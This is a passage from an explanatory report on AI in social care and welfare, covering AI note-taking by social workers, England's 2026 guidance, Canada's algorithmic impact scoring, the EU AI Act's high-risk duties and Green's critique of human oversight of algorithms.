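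AI note-taking may also help social workers understand a visit better, because someone who isn't typing may notice things a transcript leaves out, such as a child who keeps glancing at the door. Experienced staff can probably gain from this without losing much, since they learned to write assessments long ago. The risk is greater for new social workers who have only ever edited drafts. In Allegheny County, newer staff's decisions matched the risk score more closely than those of experienced staff. This fits the concern but does not prove that the tool weakened anyone's judgement, because inexperienced people may defer more to any source of advice.

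No published experiment appears to have tested whether note-taking tools make social workers worse at finding errors. The broader evidence is about people deferring to automated systems at a given moment. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, which says people accept wrong automated advice because they miss warning signs or believe the system knows better. Neither explanation requires any loss of skill, so a social worker could accept a bad draft on her first day with the software.

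A council could test for loss of skill fairly easily. It could introduce the tool to randomly chosen teams six months before the others, then ask everyone to write up the same recorded interview unaided and to find the errors in the same flawed draft. If the teams with the tool did worse at either task, the council could ask all its staff to write some assessments by hand. Until a council runs such a test, it seems prudent to have newly qualified social workers write their own notes for a while before they start correcting the software's. They would then save less time, though they may be the staff who need it most.

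Better software design might also help. A tool could link each sentence in a draft to the transcript passage that supports it, and mark sentences with no clear support. This would make invented statements easier to find. It would not help staff find omissions, and it might make social workers too trusting, as readable explanations seem to have done with clinicians. Hiding the draft until the social worker has entered the main points of the visit would address omissions more directly, although tired staff could type a few words just to get past the screen.

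### The November 2026 guidance

Social workers had good reason to want national rules. Some councils in the Ada Lovelace study banned AI transcription from statutory (legally required) work, such as formal child protection meetings, while others were keen to use it wherever they could. Some police forces banned it from joint meetings with social workers and children. Bruff said that healthcare regulators treat these tools as clinical devices, so a social worker and a nurse at the same meeting may have to follow different rules. In its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, the Department for Education admitted it had "limited information" on the use of AI in practice.

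On 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published joint guidance for England, along with a quick guide for practitioners. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the joint guidance as a foundation that the departments expect to add to. They wrote it mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. In September the Department of Health and Social Care had already published separate advice for adult care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which covers topics including care planning and assessment tools.

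The November guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. It is meant to help employers make informed decisions about which AI to adopt and to reduce differences between councils. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children, said at its launch that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". She also wanted practitioners and their professional judgement to remain central. Together, these statements divide the work reasonably between the employer, who chooses and tests the tool, trains staff and gives them time, and the social worker, who applies judgement to the individual record.

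But the guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties, and a council does not break the law simply by departing from it. Existing law still applies, including data protection law, which requires councils to keep personal data accurate whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. A court or an ombudsman might also ask why a council ignored national advice. Still, a council that gives its staff no time to check drafts is more likely to face a complaint about a particular mistake than a penalty for the policy that caused it.

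As well as guidance, the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked the government to extend its pilots and measure more than efficiency, set up a national centre for evidence on AI in public services, and have councils register their transcription tools publicly, as Newcastle has done. Registration would help a judge, or someone who was in care as a child, find out whether AI might have written part of a file. A label on the document itself would be better, because people rarely consult a register before reading a record.

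### Who answers for an error the social worker missed

At present, responsibility falls mostly on the social worker. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, even though they differ widely on how reliable the tools are. The institute warned that they could face professional or legal repercussions for inaccuracies the software introduced. Scotland's regulator, the SSSC, tells care workers in *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) that AI is not responsible for their actions and decisions, "you are". They must check AI recommendations before acting on them and report any problem to their manager straight away.

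There is a good argument for this rule. Someone has to vouch for a record, and the person who was in the room knows best what happened. If social workers could blame the software, some would read their drafts even less carefully. Many social workers also accept the responsibility willingly, as part of their professional ethics.

The rule is unfair when the employer has made proper checking impossible. A social worker who pastes in the wrong child's name after a two-minute read should answer for it if she had time to read properly. If her manager had doubled her visits because the tool was supposed to save time, the manager should answer for it too. If the software omits the same kind of remark from hundreds of records, no individual social worker could have seen the pattern, so the council should have found it by sampling, and the supplier should have to fix it. Bruff asked whether responsibility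 should extend to the companies that build the underlying models. A council can settle part of this in its contract by requiring the supplier to disclose known faults and report any update that changes how the software writes summaries.

For a person whose record is wrong, getting it put right matters more than establishing who is to blame. She can ask the council to correct it under data protection law, but first she has to see the file and recognise the mistake. If the council has already refused her help with washing because of the error, it also has to trace every decision that relied on the record and make those decisions again. That will be much harder if it has deleted the recording, because the only evidence left will be her own account and a well-written note that contradicts it.

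## Legal duties in Canada and the European Union: assessment, oversight and training

Canada and the European Union (EU) have made compulsory several of the safeguards in England's guidance on AI in social care, which creates no new legal duties. A Canadian department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines its duties. The EU instead lists the uses of AI it considers high-risk and applies broadly the same duties to all of them.

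### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, sets administrative rules for the federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system used to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. This includes rule-based software as well as machine learning, so a formula like Robodebt's would have needed an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision.

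The directive binds only federal institutions, whereas the provinces run most social assistance and child protection. It is also an internal rule, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks it.

Before launching a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current scoring. Answers to 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and answers to 41 questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it can deduct 15% from the raw impact score:

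final score = raw impact score × 0.85 if mitigation is 62 or more; otherwise, the raw impact score

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The table shows the main duties in the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive and the questionnaire in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
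|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Who makes the final decision | Can be the system | Can be the system | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

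Duties to explain decisions also increase with the level. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At Levels III and IV, it must give clients an individual explanation in plain language whenever it refuses them a benefit. At every level, it must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards and tell people how to challenge a decision.

*SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, gives June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. It overstates the Level IV duty by describing it as an independent audit. The 2023 text requires the department either to obtain a review by two experts or to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

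### Scoring an invented benefits system

Suppose a federal department buys a model that predicts which disability benefit claims contain an overpayment. The department holds payment on high-scoring claims until an officer checks them. The questions and maximum scores below come from the official questionnaire, but the points for each area are invented.

| Area | What the department answers | Points | Maximum |
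|---|---|---|---|
| Project | It serves disadvantaged groups, and the subject attracts public scrutiny | 14 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built and configured it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It is a trade secret and hard to explain | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | Delays could seriously affect people's income and health for months | 29 | 52 |
| Data | It combines personal information from several sources | 30 | 55 |
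| Total | | 95 | 169 |

The raw score is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the system stays at Level III, and an officer must make the final decision. With one more point, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The department may then let the system decide alone, and no longer has to have staff complete a course or get its top official's approval. A step as minor as removing names from the data could earn the extra point.

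The same thing can happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99. Rewarding departments for good safeguards makes sense, but doing so this way can remove other safeguards that may matter more. An audit trail helps an investigator reconstruct a wrong decision, whereas an officer might have prevented it. It would be safer to let mitigation points reduce the paperwork and leave the human decision in place.

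The weights can also understate serious harm. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points anywhere else would get 31%, or Level II, so it could make decisions without a person. No real benefits system would score zero on data, but the example shows how much the level depends on factors other than the effect on people. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that officials set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The percentages therefore depend on officials' judgement, even though they look like measurements.

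A department must also choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it gives departments an incentive not to investigate. For example, a department that has never found out how long a suspended payment affects people could record the effects as brief. Some questions, such as whether the training data represent the people served, offer "unsure" as an answer, and all the risk questions should.

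### Departments that assess themselves

A published assessment for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, shows how much these assessments depend on the department's own view. Officials have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, about 300,000 times a year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department could close old cases where the model predicts no change.

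The department gave the model 30 points, which put it at Level I. Of these, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the system connects to other computer systems (4 points). Only six came from the questions about how long the effects would last, how easily they could be reversed, and what they would do to people's rights, equality, health and economic interests. The department chose the mildest answer to each of these questions. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many had lost their jobs.

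But in the same document, the department says the worst case is that the model wrongly marks a file as needing no change when the claimant is owed more money. It says officers will recalculate the benefit if the claimant asks. At Level I, however, the department doesn't have to tell claimants that it uses the model, so they may never know to ask. Random manual checks should find some of these mistakes, but the other claimants would stay underpaid.

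The department also reports that the model identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". If this means that 90% of the files it marks as unchanged really are, closing 100,000 such files would leave 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. If it means that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the figure does not show how many of the closed files are wrong. A peer reviewer would probably have asked which was meant, and peer review was also the review most likely to question the department's low rating of the model. But the model didn't need peer review because the department had rated it Level I.

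Departments choose their own peer reviewers for systems at higher impact levels, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. The current instructions require departments to approve their assessments, but the decision remains inside the department. Having someone outside the department rescore a random sample of assessments, including those at Level I, would be a stronger check.

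Published assessments also do not cover systems that nobody assessed. Canada now has a federal AI register, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what it omits. Comparing the register with the published assessments would show which listed systems appear to lack an assessment, although a department could leave a system out of both.

Even an honest assessment can miss what people experience. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visa applications with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited effects. Applicants described long waits that disrupted their lives, and had to compare cases to guess the reasons for decisions. Das and colleagues argue that a questionnaire of mostly fixed answers does not capture such harm well. People who post on Reddit may be unusually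 frustrated, and they could rarely know whether the system had affected their case, so the study is better evidence of what the assessment leaves out than of what the system did.

The questionnaire has improved since the Employment Insurance assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone. This suits systems that select people for checks, which can harm people before any official decision. Canada also deserves credit for publishing every answer in the Employment Insurance assessment, which lets outsiders challenge the rating. Britain's DWP, by contrast, withheld 17 fields from the record of its advances model.

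### Which welfare systems the EU considers high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for providers, which develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, which use it. A welfare agency that buys a model is normally a deployer. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it would have had both sets of duties under the Act.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The preamble mentions social security, housing assistance and support for people who are ill, old or unemployed. The table applies this wording to systems like those in the earlier cases, but regulators and courts may interpret some of it differently.

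| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for benefit claims | High-risk | It evaluates individuals and affects who gets paid |
| Income averaging like Robodebt's | Outside the Act | People wrote all the rules, so it is probably not AI as the Act defines it |
| Prediction that determines a jobseeker's access to training | High-risk | It affects access to a public service |
| Risk score for reports of child abuse | Unclear | An investigation is not obviously a benefit or service |
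| Transcription of a home visit | Not high-risk | It only prepares material for an assessment |
| AI draft of a care needs assessment | May be high-risk | A council could base the person's eligibility on it |

A system on the list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the decision. The Act allows this for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The preamble's examples of preparatory work include translating documents and processing speech.

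The exception does not apply if a system profiles people, as a fraud score does. An agency therefore can't call such a score preparatory just because a caseworker opens the file afterwards. It could still argue that choosing whom to check is not assessing eligibility, and that its model was therefore never on the list. That argument is weak when the check delays a payment, but stronger when the benefit continues during the check.

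Generative AI is harder to classify. A supplier can reasonably describe a summary of a home visit as preparatory, but an omission in the summary may determine whether the council offers care. The supplier makes the first judgement about whether the exception applies and must document that judgement, although it may know little about how a council uses the summaries.

Canada's wider scope has an advantage. A welfare agency in the EU could avoid the AI Act by replacing a machine-learning model with a crude formula, even if the formula made more mistakes. Equality and data protection law would still apply to the formula.

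### What a welfare agency must do under the AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. But a caseworker who is aware of automation bias may still accept a wrong score, and Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to test how many errors caseworkers catch.

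Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This is a better standard than course attendance, but it is harder to enforce because the Act sets no minimum time per case and no required test result. An inspector could ask an agency for the results of tests with planted errors, examples of decisions that staff changed, and workload figures for the same period.

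The agency must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but a benefits agency should keep them for as long as someone might need them to challenge a decision. Dutch parents are still seeking compensation for decisions made more than a decade ago.

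Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The agency must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the Article 27 assessment does not produce a score, so an agency cannot use a point for record-keeping to avoid the requirement for a human decision. But without a score, it is also easier to write a vague assessment. The agency must send the results to the national regulator, which does not have to approve them, and a summary goes into an EU database. The preamble encourages agencies to involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not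 require it. Amsterdam's voluntary FRAIA covered many of the same issues, and the city still launched a pilot that its benefit recipients' council had opposed.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, studied this right together with the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new right is broader in one respect, because it applies even if a person made the decision. But the claimant must request the explanation, whereas Canada requires one with every refusal at Levels III and IV. The right may also be of little use to a claimant if a model selected them for a stressful check and a caseworker then approved their claim.

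The pressure these duties put on agencies depends partly on national law. Each EU country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a welfare agency that breaks the same rule as a company might not be fined.

### The postponement, and what applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, after calls for simpler rules, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

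The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces a fraud model shortly before the duties start could run it for more than two years before having to comply.

The Commission also proposed changing Article 4, on AI literacy, which since February 2025 has required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Under the proposal, governments and the Commission would instead encourage such measures. The wording of Article 4 matters less to a welfare agency than to most employers, because Article 26 separately requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. Data protection law gives the agency another reason to train staff now, since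 staff who do not understand a system's output cannot take a meaningful part in the decision.

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties start, the GDPR provides most of the protection. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. National law can authorise such decisions, but only with suitable safeguards. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an agency cannot avoid this restriction by having an official sign the decision if the official draws heavily on a score. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which usually includes benefit profiling.

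Claimants also already have some right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision must be able to learn, in understandable terms, how the company used their data to reach the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights. The same right applies to public bodies, but the case concerned automated decisions, so it may not help a claimant whose caseworker gave an automated score only modest weight.

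The postponement therefore takes less protection from claimants when a system decides about them than when it selects them or informs a caseworker. In the latter two cases, they lose, for now, the AI Act's requirements for trained overseers and an assessment of all their fundamental rights.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Both the Canadian directive and the AI Act assume that a suitable person can catch a system's mistakes. Green disputes this after examining 41 policy documents, including Canada's directive and the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. The argument has five steps:

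1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition nevertheless reassures politicians, courts and the public, so agencies adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.
5. When a system causes harm, its managers and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

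Green supports the claim that people oversee algorithms badly with evidence from several fields. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool recommended releasing. People can also give too much weight to whatever an algorithm measures, even if they don't simply follow its recommendation.

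Judging when an algorithm's predictions are wrong can also be harder than making a prediction from scratch. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, then asks the same staff to identify the algorithm's errors.

Green uses the 2016 case *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* to show how oversight legitimises doubtful systems. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because judges have no reason to see a score that must never change a sentence. If the score is supposed to improve sentencing, it must change some sentences, and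 the court's concerns about its quality remain.

The argument about blame rests partly on a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen to use such an inaccurate system.

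Several welfare agencies have reasoned as this critique predicts. DWP cited the caseworker's final decision as a reason to keep a model that produced unequal referrals, even though the caseworker could not correct that inequality. English social workers take responsibility for AI errors that their employers may not have given them time to find. Neither example proves that the agency would have rejected the tool without a human in the loop. The claim about legitimacy is plausible, but nobody has measured how many systems agencies adopt for that reason.

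### Institutional oversight as an alternative

Green proposes moving the main burden from the caseworker to the agency, which would have to justify a system before using it. Green does not propose removing people from decisions.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, since some uses would be unjust even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far testing and transparency justify trusting the algorithm.

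| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people | People alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people |

In the two cells marked "mainly people", the agency could add the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it helped. The agency might leave the calculation of a fixed winter payment to the algorithm. Deciding whether a child is safe at home takes a great deal of judgement, so the agency would need evidence that even a good model improved social workers' decisions.

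If the agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it would test the combination in experiments, perhaps first with members of the public and then with its own staff. Testing only the model's accuracy would not be enough. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

The agency would then publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body before going ahead. Green's model for cities is a surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to report on any surveillance technology they propose. The city council discusses the report in public before it approves or rejects the plan. American federal and state agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

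Canada already does part of this by requiring assessment, publication and, at most impact levels, peer review. But neither its 2023 directive nor the AI Act expressly requires an agency to show, before launch, that its own staff make better decisions with the system than without it. That comparison is the most useful part of the proposal, and an agency could adopt it without waiting for a new law.

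### Objections to Green's argument

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The Colorado child protection trial is evidence of this, though its results are only just statistically significant. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and calls it an open question to what extent better design could improve oversight. For example, asking people to form a view before they see the algorithm's advice has helped in some experiments. An agency still has reason to test its own oversight, because it wouldn't otherwise know whether its staff resembled Colorado's social workers or London's police.

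Much of the critique's evidence also concerns predictions, whereas benefits staff often check facts. A judge cannot know at the time of the decision whether a defendant will reoffend, and may never learn whether the score was right. A caseworker with a payslip can see that a Robodebt notice is wrong without knowing more about statistics than the system's designers. A human decision may therefore protect people well against a false record but poorly against a biased score. The rules in Canada and the EU would be more useful if they required agencies to specify which errors each reviewer should catch.

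Small tests may not predict what happens in practice, so requiring proof before launch also has drawbacks. Amsterdam's corrected model passed its test but then failed with real applicants. The benefits in Colorado appeared in hospital records, which no laboratory experiment could have produced, and a rule demanding conclusive evidence beforehand might have prevented the Colorado trial. A better rule would require laboratory tests first, then a limited trial with a comparison group and an agreed point at which the agency would stop.

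Public approval can also create the false confidence that Green attributes to human oversight. New Zealand's parliament voted for a broad power to automate welfare decisions. If a particular system goes wrong, a minister can now point to that vote, although parliament never examined the system. Approving each system separately would avoid this, but members might still give little weight to the objections of benefit recipients. Recipients are a minority of voters, and other people tend to overestimate their trust in AI. Any public review should therefore require the agency to consult recipients directly and answer their objections in writing before the vote.
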